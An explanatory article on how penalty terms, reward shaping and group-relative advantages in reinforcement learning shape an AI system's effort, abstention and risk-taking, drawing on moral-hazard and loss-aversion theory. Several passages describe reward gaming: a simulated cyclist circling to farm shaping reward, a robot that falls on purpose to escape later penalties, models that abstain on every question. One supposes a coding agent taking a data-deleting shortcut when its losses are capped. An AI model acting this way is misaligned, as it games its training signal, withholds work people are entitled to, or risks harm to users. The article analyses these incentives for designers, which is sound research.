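# Penalty terms and downside-sensitive rewards in training AI systems

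## Rewards, penalties and the difference between effort and risk

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots. The scoring rule can also subtract points, for example when a simulated car crashes or a language model gives a wrong answer. This deduction is called a penalty term, and its size relative to a reward of 1 for success is the penalty weight, which researchers often write as λ (lambda).

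A penalty changes which behaviour scores best, but it is harder to predict how the behaviour will change. A system may learn to do its task more carefully or to attempt less of it, and either way it incurs fewer penalties. Distinguishing the two requires some terms, most of them from standard reinforcement learning theory.

### How reinforcement learning works

OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an introduction to reinforcement learning, describes a loop in which the system repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number for how good or bad the situation now is. The policy is the rule that selects the actions, and training changes this rule. An attempt is one full sequence of these steps from start to finish (also called a "trajectory", "episode" or "rollout"), and the return is the sum of its rewards.

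*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out random and, over many attempts, settles on heating the room when it is cold. Now suppose the designer wants to save fuel and subtracts 3 points for every step with the heater on, in a house so cold that the heater must run every second step to hold the target temperature. Each pair of steps then earns 2 points and loses 3. Leaving the heater off earns 0, so the best policy under this reward leaves the room cold, and the training algorithm is working correctly when it finds that policy. This is a collapse into inaction, in which the system avoids the penalty by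 no longer attempting the task.

Rewards that arrive late often count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, so that the return becomes

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

OpenAI gives an intuitive reason for discounting future rewards, that money now is worth more than money later, and a mathematical one, that an endless sum of rewards may otherwise have no finite value. Discounting matters for penalties because many bad outcomes come late. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a 10-point penalty for a crash twenty steps from now counts for only about 1.2 points in the current decision. Language model training usually doesn't discount. Lambert explains that it typically treats the whole response as one action, gives it one reward and sets γ to 1, so a penalty for a wrong final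 answer applies in full to every word that led up to it.

The goal of training is to raise the expected return, the average over many attempts. A fixed penalty lowers that average by its size multiplied by how often the system incurs it.

### The advantage and group-relative training

A return of 60 points may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so many algorithms learn from the advantage instead of the raw return. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. It is defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, and V is the expected return from *s* when the policy chooses as usual. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change.

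Estimating V normally takes an additional model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known form of group-relative training, does without one. The policy produces several responses to the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a description of how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, gives the advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* responses as

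$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread). DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. The version in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, includes a small constant that prevents division by zero when every response in a group has earned the same reward.

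Two hypothetical groups of four responses show how a penalty works in this formula. In the first group, a model answers a hard question wrongly three times and says "I don't know" once. If wrong answers and abstentions (responses that decline to answer) both earn 0, all four rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0. Their mean is −0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the abstention receives an advantage of +1.73. In the second group, the model answers an easy question correctly three times, earning +1 each time, and abstains once, earning 0. This abstention receives an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore makes "I don't know" more likely on the hard question and less likely on the easy one.

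An abstention worth 0 gets a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones. This favors abstaining when the chance of being right is below λ/(1+λ), which is one half for λ = 1, two thirds for λ = 2 and about 91% for λ = 10. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) derive the same threshold from when a rational agent would rather abstain than answer.

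Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group that holds only right and wrong answers, rewards of +1 and 0 therefore produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of +1 and −20. A penalty for errors changes the advantages only when some responses are neither right nor wrong, such as abstentions. So under standard GRPO, a penalty on questions that the model always answers adds no pressure towards better answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation because, as Lambert explains, it inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Under Dr. GRPO, a larger penalty does increase the pressure, much as a higher learning rate would, so two experiments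 with the same λ can apply quite different pressures depending on which variant they use.

### Four ways to make bad outcomes count

A fixed penalty term subtracts a set amount whenever a specified bad outcome or action occurs. Mohamadi and colleagues give a language model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) holds the penalty at 1 and adjusts the reward for "I don't know" instead. The best policy will still incur a fixed penalty wherever the expected gain is larger.

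A hard constraint is a limit that a system must not exceed, however much reward it would gain by doing so. For example, a designer might require a delivery robot to make as many deliveries as it can while colliding on no more than one trip in a thousand.

An objective that gives more weight to the worst outcomes changes how training averages rewards, but not the individual rewards themselves. A trading program might learn to improve its average reward over its worst 5% of days, whereas ordinary training would use the average over all days.

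Reward shaping adds positive or negative reward only to guide learning towards a goal that should stay the same. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the system trains on the task reward R plus an added term F, while the designer judges its performance on R alone. Bahrpeyma also recounts a 1998 experiment in which shaping went wrong. A simulated cyclist received extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly.

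A negative reward can be either a penalty or shaping, depending on its purpose. A deduction of 0.1 per step is a penalty, and part of the goal, if it stands for fuel that somebody has to pay for, but it is shaping if it is only a nudge to finish sooner. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a penalty is normally meant to change it. Papers on language models also use the term "KL penalty" for a deduction applied when the model drifts away from its starting point. This is a different device from both, because it isn't tied to any particular bad outcome.

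### Effort and exposure

A system can lower its expected penalty by increasing effort or by reducing exposure. Effort is the work it does to succeed at a task it attempts, such as reasoning, checking and taking productive actions. Exposure is how much it opens itself to the bad outcome by attempting, answering or acting. In an exam with negative marking, a student can make fewer mistakes by revising harder, which raises effort, or by leaving difficult questions blank, which reduces exposure.

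For question answering, simple arithmetic connects the two. Coverage is the share of questions that the system attempts, and conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among those it attempts. Then

error rate = coverage × (1 − conditional accuracy)

and the expected penalty per question is λ times that. A lower error rate alone cannot show which of the factors moved. Where errors or misdeeds can escape detection, a count of penalties is weaker evidence still: as the post *Reward Function Design* points out, a penalty for lying looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught.

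In an invented test of 100 questions, a model at baseline answers all of them, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. After training with a penalty, it makes only 5 errors. The table shows three ways this could have happened. Forced-answer accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly when it must answer every question.

| | Baseline | Selective abstention | Random abstention | Better work |
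|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 65 | 20 | 95 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 30 | 75 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 25% | 100% |
| Conditional accuracy | 80% | 93% | 80% | 95% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Score at λ = 2 | 40 | 55 | 10 | 85 |

Under selective abstention, the model declines the 30 questions on which it is least confident. It would have answered 15 of them correctly and 15 incorrectly. If it had to answer them, its correct answers would rise from 65 to 80, the same as at baseline, so it cannot solve any problems it could not solve before.

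Its conditional accuracy has still risen from 80% to 93%, because the set of answered questions has changed. The model was right on only half of the 30 questions it dropped, against 80% overall, so dropping them raised the average for the rest. In the same way, a hospital that turns away its sickest patients will report a better survival rate even if its surgeons have not improved. Abstaining at random would not raise conditional accuracy. Higher conditional accuracy at lower coverage is therefore evidence that the model tends to abstain where it would have been wrong, which is useful to anyone who relies on its answers, but not that it has become better at solving problems.

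The last row gives each policy's score when each error deducts 2 points. Better work scores highest by a wide margin, but selective abstention also beats the baseline. A model that cannot solve 15 more problems can still raise its score by declining 30.

Mohamadi and colleagues report a similar result from a real experiment. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. As they raised λ from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and conditional accuracy rose from 88.6% to 95.8%. Abstention rose from almost nothing to 34.39%, and the share of problems solved fell from nearly 89% to about 63%. The model lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided. With a penalty of 10 points per error, that trade still raises the average score from about −0.25 to +0.35. Exposure clearly fell, but these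 figures don't show whether the model's mathematics also got better or worse. On logic puzzles with λ = 20, the same researchers found that the model collapsed into abstaining every time. Its error rate of zero means little there, and its conditional accuracy is undefined because there are no answers to divide by.

### Measures that separate the two

Forced-answer accuracy is the most direct test of skill in question answering, provided that the tester uses the same questions before and after training. However, an instruction not to abstain is unfamiliar to a model that has learned to do so, and a small drop in accuracy may reflect the instruction more than any loss of ability. A clear rise is easier to interpret, and together with steady coverage it would be good evidence that the model had improved at the task itself.

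Systems that act, such as a coding agent that edits files and runs programs, need a different measure. Productive actions per attempt counts the steps that plausibly advance the task, such as reading the relevant file or running the tests before submitting a change. If an agent refuses half of its tasks and works on the rest as before, its productive actions per task assigned fall by half, but its productive actions per task attempted stay the same. Evaluators also have to define which actions are productive, since an agent that repeats one search ten times takes many actions but makes little progress.

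Reasoning length is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least trustworthy. If a model starts to decline hard questions, which tend to need the longest reasoning, its average length falls even if it reasons just as long as before on the questions it still answers. Comparing matched questions removes this problem, but length may also grow for reasons unrelated to care. *OR Else* cites a bias in GRPO's objective that can favour longer responses. Reasoning also lengthens where errors carry no penalty. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and its responses grew steadily longer while its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Showing that a penalty made a model think longer therefore requires a comparison with a second training run that uses the same algorithm and questions but no penalty.

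## How a penalty differs from reward shaping in theory

One form of reward shaping provably leaves the best policy (the one with the highest expected return) unchanged in every task. A penalty, by contrast, has a lasting effect only if it changes the best policy. Otherwise, a system that trains for long enough will end up behaving as it would have without the penalty.

### Shaping with a potential

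The theory grew out of failures like that of the simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016) gives a small example of this failure in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The cyclist loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so every loop with as many steps back as forward gains points overall. Without discounting, a cyclist that loops forever collects more points than one that reaches the goal.

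The solution, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to charge for the way back. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s) (phi), called its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state looks. A move from *s* to the next state *s′* then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a step forward earns 3 extra points, a step back loses 3, and a loop earns no extra points overall. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form does not change which policies are best.

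The proof needs only addition. Suppose an attempt passes through four states, *s₀* to *s₃*. The extra rewards, with the usual discounting, add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an attempt of *N* steps, what remains is

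$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the other term is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank.

The same argument works from any state. The expected return Q(s, a) of every action in state *s* falls by Φ(s), and so does the average V(s), so the advantage, Q minus V, does not change. Klassen points out that these identities hold for every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

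If shaping doesn't change the true advantages, it can only help while the system's estimates of them are still poor. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. The ideal potential would therefore be the true value of each state under the best policy, which the designer usually doesn't know.

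### End states and other conditions

The proof depends on the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N). In a task that never ends, this term shrinks toward zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, meaning its size never exceeds some fixed number. Without a bound, the argument can fail. For example, if γ were 0.9 and the potential doubled at every step, the term would grow.

Most training uses attempts that end, a case the original treatment did not fully cover. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first gives 1000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the shaped reward favours the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its own reward is 0. Grześ rejects an earlier suggestion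 to give no shaping reward on the last step, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier, in the states just before the end.

His rule is that the potential must be zero in whatever state an attempt stops, even if it stops because of a time limit, which can happen in any state. The same state may keep its ordinary potential in attempts that continue past it. With a zero at the end, the last step takes back whatever potential the system had built up. Bahrpeyma adds that designers who let a program learn the potential must impose the zero themselves, since learning does not guarantee it.

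### Is the potential form the only safe one?

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Among extra rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, the potential form is the only one that preserves the best policy in every possible environment, apart from rescaling the whole reward. As Bahrpeyma explains, another bonus or deduction may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment, but the designer has to check that it does.

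Many designers use shaping rewards without this guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for small grid-world games, including one-off bonuses for picking up a key and penalties for standing still. These rewards didn't have to take the potential form, so the theorem did not necessarily apply to them. In a game that required the system to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% with shaping that the language model had revised after short test runs. In a game about crossing a gap in a field of lava, the success rate was 64.4% without shaping and 38.2% with the language model's first-draft shaping, although results varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs.

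In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko widened the class of safe rewards by proving that the potential may change during learning, provided that each step uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma warns that this condition can be broken in practice, because many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later. If the program updates the potential of only one of the two states in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost for that attempt.

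In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the system's own current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a factor η (eta), as the potential. They prove that learning converges in small tasks, where the system can keep a table of all its estimates, if η lies between −1 and (1−γ)/(1+γ). At γ = 0.99, that upper limit is about 0.005. In their tests on 40 Atari games, however, an η of about 2 gave the best overall results. That is outside the proven range for any γ, so the convergence proof does not explain any speed-up.

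A harder case is the novelty bonus, which rewards a system for visiting unfamiliar states and can distract it from the task. In 2015 researchers proposed a way to convert any bonus into potential form, but as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts, a 2022 study showed that the conversion can still change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues also tested three newer conversions on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long attempts and very rare rewards, and none did better than the raw bonus. Their own method did. It compares the system's estimates of task reward and bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is preferable. They prove that some of the rewards this method can produce preserve the best policy but have no potential form. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee assumes, among other things, that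 training eventually settles on stable policies.

All of these results concern the best policy, but real systems stop training before they reach it. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning in neural networks, even though in theory this should have no effect. Potential-based shaping can therefore change what a trained system does, especially when training is short, but it cannot change which behaviour is optimal.

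### A penalty that changes the best policy

A walking robot has to reach a goal that pays 1 point. A short route takes 5 steps but carries a 10% risk of a fall, after which the robot does not reach the goal. A safe route takes 15 steps. Each step costs 0.02 points, and the robot pays for the whole route even if it falls. There is no discounting. With a penalty of *P* points for a fall, the expected returns are

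short route: 0.9 × 1 − 5 × 0.02 − 0.1P = 0.8 − 0.1P

safe route: 1 − 15 × 0.02 = 0.7

Without a penalty, the short route is better. Once *P* exceeds 1, the best policy changes to the safe route, where the robot takes three times as many steps but never falls. This is presumably the change the designer wanted.

Now suppose the safe route takes 60 steps. It is then worth 1 − 60 × 0.02 = −0.2, which is less than the 0 the robot would get by quitting at once. The short route remains the best choice until *P* reaches 8. Beyond that, the short route is also worth less than 0, so the best policy is to quit.

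| Fall penalty | Value of the short route | Best choice if the safe route takes 15 steps | Best choice if the safe route takes 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Short route | Short route |
| 2 | 0.6 | Safe route | Short route |
| 9 | −0.1 | Safe route | Quit |

The same 9-point penalty makes the robot careful in one case and inactive in the other. The result depends on whether the robot has a safe way to do the job that still earns more reward than doing nothing.

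Potential-based shaping could not have caused either switch. Suppose the designer tries to keep the robot away from the drop by giving the edge of the short route a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0. The robot loses 10 points when it steps onto the edge and regains them when it leaves, whether it reaches firm ground or falls, because the fall is an end state and has a potential of 0. More generally, if the starting point has a potential of *c*, shaping lowers the value of the short route, the safe route and quitting by *c* each, so their order stays the same.

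If the designer forgot the rule about end states and left the fall with a potential of −10, the robot would lose 10 points on every fall and never get them back, which is exactly a fall penalty of 10. The mistake that Grześ describes may therefore unintentionally turn shaping into a penalty, or into a prize if the potential is positive.

### When a penalty is only a label

A negative number in a reward function does not necessarily discourage any behavior. If every attempt at a task lasts exactly 60 steps, subtracting 1 point at each step lowers the return of every policy by 60. A designer might call this deduction a penalty, but it does not change which policy is best. Likewise, in a test where every attempt ends in either success or failure, paying 1 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to paying 0 for success and −1 for failure.

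This equivalence no longer holds when the system can influence how long an attempt lasts. A constant of *c* points per step then adds *c* times the number of steps, so a negative constant favours short attempts and a positive one favours long attempts. The 0.02 points the robot loses per step are such a constant, and they strongly affect its choice of route. Without this loss, the short route is worth 0.9 − 0.1P and the safe route is worth 1, so the safe route is better even with no fall penalty. If the loss rises to 0.08 points per step, the 15-step safe route is worth −0.2 and the short route 0.5 − 0.1P. A fall penalty of 2 is then no longer enough to move the robot to the safe route, and a penalty above 5 makes it quit. A designer who wants a more careful robot may therefore get further by reducing the loss per step than by increasing the fall penalty.

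Positive constants have the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues warn that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay their end, whereas a bonus given once for reaching a milestone at least cannot accumulate.

Potential-based shaping avoids both effects because the reward on the last step compensates for the rewards on earlier steps. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 everywhere except at the end, where it is 0, the system loses 1 point on every step before the last and 10 points on the last. The discounted total is −10 for an attempt of one step, −1 − 0.9 × 10 = −10 for two steps, and −10 for any other length, so finishing sooner doesn't reduce the loss.

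Group-relative training can also make the size of a penalty irrelevant, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it in any group that contains only right and wrong answers. The size matters again when the group also includes abstentions. The next table shows how the advantages shift in a group with two right answers worth 1 point each, one wrong answer worth −λ and one abstention worth 0.

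| Penalty weight λ | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| 10 | +0.65 | −1.73 | +0.43 |
| Extremely large | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

As λ grows, the abstention goes from being as bad as an error to nearly as good as a right answer. The wrong answer widens the scale so much that the 1-point difference between a right answer and the abstention almost disappears. A heavier penalty in such a group therefore weakens the push towards right answers and strengthens the push towards abstention, even though the reward for a right answer has not changed.

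Potential-based shaping would not change these advantages. All responses in a group start from the same question, so shaping changes each response's total reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes that amount.

### When ending an attempt weakens other penalties

Some designers enforce safety limits by cutting the reward when a system breaks one. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity. At each step, a number δ (delta) between 0 and 1 measures how badly the robot is violating its limits, for instance on joint speed or the force of its footfalls. The training algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, as if the attempt had ended with probability δ. If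 the robot breaks a hard limit, for instance by falling, δ is 1 and all reward stops. For soft limits, the researchers capped δ at 25%. They started the cap at 5% and raised it gradually over the first 60% of training, because strict limits at the start can lead a robot to settle into overly cautious behaviour.

This scheme interferes with ordinary penalties. Suppose the robot earns a task reward r⁺ and pays a penalty of λψ for the power it uses, where ψ (psi) is the amount of power. The reward it actually collects is

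$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - \lambda\psi) = (1-\delta)r^+ - (1-\delta)\lambda\psi$$

The factor 1 − δ shrinks the penalty as well as the reward. A violation therefore reduces the power penalty just when the robot is likely to be using a lot of power, since power rises with joint speed and torque, which the limits are meant to contain. If a violent lunge earns 1 point for the task and incurs a power penalty of 2, the net reward is −1. The robot then loses only 0.75 points on that step when δ is 0.25, and nothing when δ is 1, however much power it used.

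A hard violation also forfeits everything the robot would have earned later, which deters the robot as long as it expects to gain points by continuing. If it expects penalties to outweigh rewards for the rest of the attempt, it has a reason to commit the violation. A robot that expects to lose 0.2 points on each of 50 remaining steps can avoid losing those 10 points by falling over now. Quitting was the best policy on the 60-step route for the same reason, but here the robot quits by having the accident that the designer wanted to prevent.

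Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve the problem by making every reward term zero or more, so cutting off reward can never benefit the robot. Instead of a penalty for using power, they give a bonus proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ (mu) sets the scale. The bonus is largest when the robot uses no power and falls towards zero as consumption rises. In simulation, the trained robot spent up to ten times less time beyond its soft limits than one trained without limits, and it broke no hard limits. These comparisons varied which limits were in force, so they support the scheme as a whole, while the case for replacing penalties with bonuses rests mainly on the algebra.

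Replacing the penalty with a bonus has its own drawbacks. A penalty proportional to power keeps growing as consumption grows, but the bonus flattens out. With μ set to half the robot's nominal peak power, as in this study, the bonus has already fallen to 14% of its maximum at peak power, so beyond that point it barely distinguishes a large excess from a much larger one. The robot also receives the bonus at every step, which suits a task where it must hold a position for as long as the attempt lasts. In a task that ends on success, the same bonus would reward the robot for delaying success.

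## When a penalty raises effort and when it only lowers risk, in theory and in people

The walking robot could choose its route but not how hard it worked. Many systems can choose both, so a penalty may make them work more carefully or attempt less. The result depends on how burdensome the extra effort is, how many errors it prevents and what reward the system receives for declining.

### A model of effort and exit

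An invented model with a single question is enough to show this. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs λ points. The system can answer carelessly at no cost and be right half the time, or it can work hard, pay *k* points for the effort and be right 80% of the time. The expected values are

careless answer: 0.5 − 0.5λ

careful answer: 0.8 − 0.2λ − k

declining: 0

A careful answer beats a careless one if 0.3(1 + λ) > k (the effort condition), because effort turns an error into a right answer 30% of the time, and the system then gains 1 point and avoids losing λ. A careful answer beats declining if 0.8 − 0.2λ > k (the participation condition). A heavier penalty makes the effort condition easier to meet and the participation condition harder.

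| Penalty weight λ | Careless answer | Careful answer (k = 0.35) | Best choice (k = 0.35) | Careful answer (k = 0.6) | Best choice (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Careless | 0.20 | Careless |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Careful | 0.10 | Careless |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.05 | Careful | −0.20 | Decline |
| 3 | −1.00 | −0.15 | Decline | −0.40 | Decline |

When effort carries a deduction of 0.35 points, the system answers carelessly if λ is below about 0.17, works hard if λ is between about 0.17 and 2.25, and declines to answer if λ is higher. When the deduction is 0.6 points, the system never works hard, whatever the penalty. It switches directly from answering carelessly to declining at λ = 1.

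The difference comes from the value of a careful answer at λ = 1, where a careless answer is worth 0, the same as declining. A careful answer is then worth 0.6 − k. If this is positive, some range of penalties produces effort, and otherwise none does. The 0.6 is the share of careless errors that effort removes, since it cuts the error rate from 50% to 20%. For other success rates too, a penalty can produce effort only if k, in units of the reward for a right answer, is less than the share of errors that effort removes.

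Penalties should therefore work best on tasks that a careless system already gets mostly right and where care removes most of the remaining errors. Suppose a careless proofreader is right about 90% of sentences and a careful one about 99%, and that taking care subtracts 0.5 points per sentence. Without a penalty, care gains only 0.09 points, which is less than it subtracts, but any λ between about 4.6 and 49 makes it the best choice. On a hard problem where effort raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, it removes only 11% of the errors. A penalty then changes whether the system works hard only if effort subtracts between 0.1 and 0.11 points. If effort subtracts less, the system works hard even without a penalty, and if it subtracts more, no penalty will make the system work hard.

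Real sets of tasks vary in how much effort they need, so one penalty can raise effort on some tasks and only lower risk on others. Suppose a system faces 100 questions, and working carefully lowers its net reward by 0.35 points on each question in one half and by 0.6 on each in the other. Without a penalty, the system answers all of them carelessly and gets 50 right. At λ = 1.5, it works carefully on the first half, with 40 right answers and 10 errors, and declines the second half. The penalty has made it work harder on every question it still answers, but someone who saw only the total of right answers fall from 50 to 40 might conclude that the penalty had just made the system more cautious.

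### Closing the exit, or charging for it

If the system has to answer, the participation condition disappears and only the effort condition remains. The system then works hard for any λ above 0.17 when effort reduces its payoff by k = 0.35 points, and for any λ above 1 when k = 0.6. A large enough penalty produces effort for any k, although the system may lose points on every question. At k = 0.6 and λ = 3, a careful answer is worth −0.4 and a careless one −1, so the system works hard to limit its losses.

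A designer can also let the system decline but deduct points when it does. If the deduction is 0.5 points, a careful answer at k = 0.6 beats declining up to λ = 3.5, and error penalties from 1 to 3.5 again produce careful work. This is an improvement only if the error penalty overstates the harm. If an error really does 3 points of damage and the effort really uses up 0.6, a careful answer loses 0.4 points on average and declining loses nothing. The deduction then makes the system work on a question it should have declined.

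### Hidden effort and limited liability

Economists call this problem hidden effort, or moral hazard, because an employer sees the result of the work but not the work itself. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) apply the theory to AI agents that clients hire. They trace the theory to a 1979 paper by Bengt Holmström. The agent first accepts or refuses the contract. If it accepts, it chooses a costly action, such as how much computing power to use. The client cannot observe that choice and can pay only for the output, which also depends on luck. Both sides get 0 without a contract, so the agent's decision has the same two steps as in the model above.

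The theory allows the employer to adjust the reward as well as the penalty. If a right answer pays *R* points instead of 1, the conditions become

effort: 0.3(R + λ) > k

participation: 0.8R − 0.2λ > k

An extra point of reward adds as much to the incentive to work as an extra point of penalty, but the reward makes the job more attractive while the penalty makes it less attractive. At k = 0.6, no penalty could produce careful work for a 1-point reward, but any reward above 2 points produces it without a penalty.

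The employer may still prefer a penalty because it is cheaper. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, a careful worker earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, which just covers the effort. At these values the worker is indifferent between all three choices, so the employer has to add a little more to make the worker prefer being careful. With a reward of 2 and no penalty, a careful worker earns 1.6 on average.

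In practice an employer usually can't take more from a worker than the worker has, which economists call limited liability. If the worker can lose at most 0.5 points, the reward has to rise to 1.5 to keep the same incentive to work. Average pay is then 1.1 points, which is 0.5 more than is needed to compensate the worker for the effort. Employers who can't punish heavily have to pay this surplus, or "rent", to get careful work.

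Limited liability also affects how much risk the worker takes. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for a success and can choose between two methods that take the same effort. A tested method succeeds 80% of the time, and a failure does 1 point of damage. A shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, but a failure deletes the client's data and does 10 points of damage. If the agent loses points for the full damage, the tested method is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the shortcut 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If its losses are capped at 1 point, the shortcut is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and becomes the agent's better choice, because both kinds of failure now lose it the same amount and the shortcut fails less often.

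A trained system has no assets that limit the size of a penalty, and a reward function can subtract any number. The training algorithm can still cap a penalty's effect, however. Some designers clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within a group also works like a cap. If 15 of 16 responses earn the same reward and one earns less, the lower-scoring response receives an advantage of −√15, or about −3.9, whether it lost 1 point or 100. A penalty proportional to the damage may therefore fail to teach the difference between mild and severe failures when each is the only failure in its group.

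### Loss aversion and prizes

Most people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, show that loss aversion can either raise or lower effort in a tournament. Workers in the tournament compete for prizes that an employer awards by rank, and each worker's output depends on both effort and luck. A worker feels a loss whenever the prize is smaller than another he or she might have won.

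The simplest case is a contest in which every winner receives the same prize *d* and everyone else receives nothing. For a worker who wins with probability *p*, taking part is worth

$$pd - \theta p(1-p)d$$

before subtracting the cost of effort. The number θ (theta) measures the strength of loss aversion, and the term it multiplies is the expected disappointment. Disappointment is greatest when the chance of winning is one half and vanishes when the result is certain. A worker with a 20% chance who tries harder moves closer to one half and so has more disappointment to fear. A worker with an 80% chance moves away from one half and has less to fear.

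With θ = 0.5, loss aversion makes a small increase in the chance of winning worth 30% less to the worker with a 20% chance and 30% more to the worker with an 80% chance. Ryvkin and Wu prove more generally that, for any distribution of luck, effort falls as loss aversion grows if fewer than half of the workers receive any prize, and rises if more than half share the same top prize.

However, the proof assumes that nobody can stay out of the tournament. Ryvkin and Wu consider this reasonable for a firm that evaluates all its staff, where refusing to take part would mean resigning. They drop the assumption in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026), which covers a different kind of contest, where rank depends on effort alone, people may stay out and receive 0, and the manager does not know how burdensome they find effort. The scheme that guarantees the most effort in the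 worst case always pays everyone the same except the person who comes last.

How harshly the manager should treat last place depends on θ. Up to θ = 1, the last person should get nothing, and everybody enters. Above 1, a small chance of winning has negative value, because the fear of disappointment outweighs the expected prize. At θ = 3, a three-person contest should pay 4/9 of the budget to each of the top two and 1/9 to the last. Even with this softer penalty, each person has only about an 82% chance of entering. The guaranteed effort also keeps falling as θ rises. A review of more than a hundred experimental studies, which Ryvkin and Wu cite in their 2024 paper, found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. That corresponds to a θ of about 1 if psychological gains and losses matter as much as the money itself.

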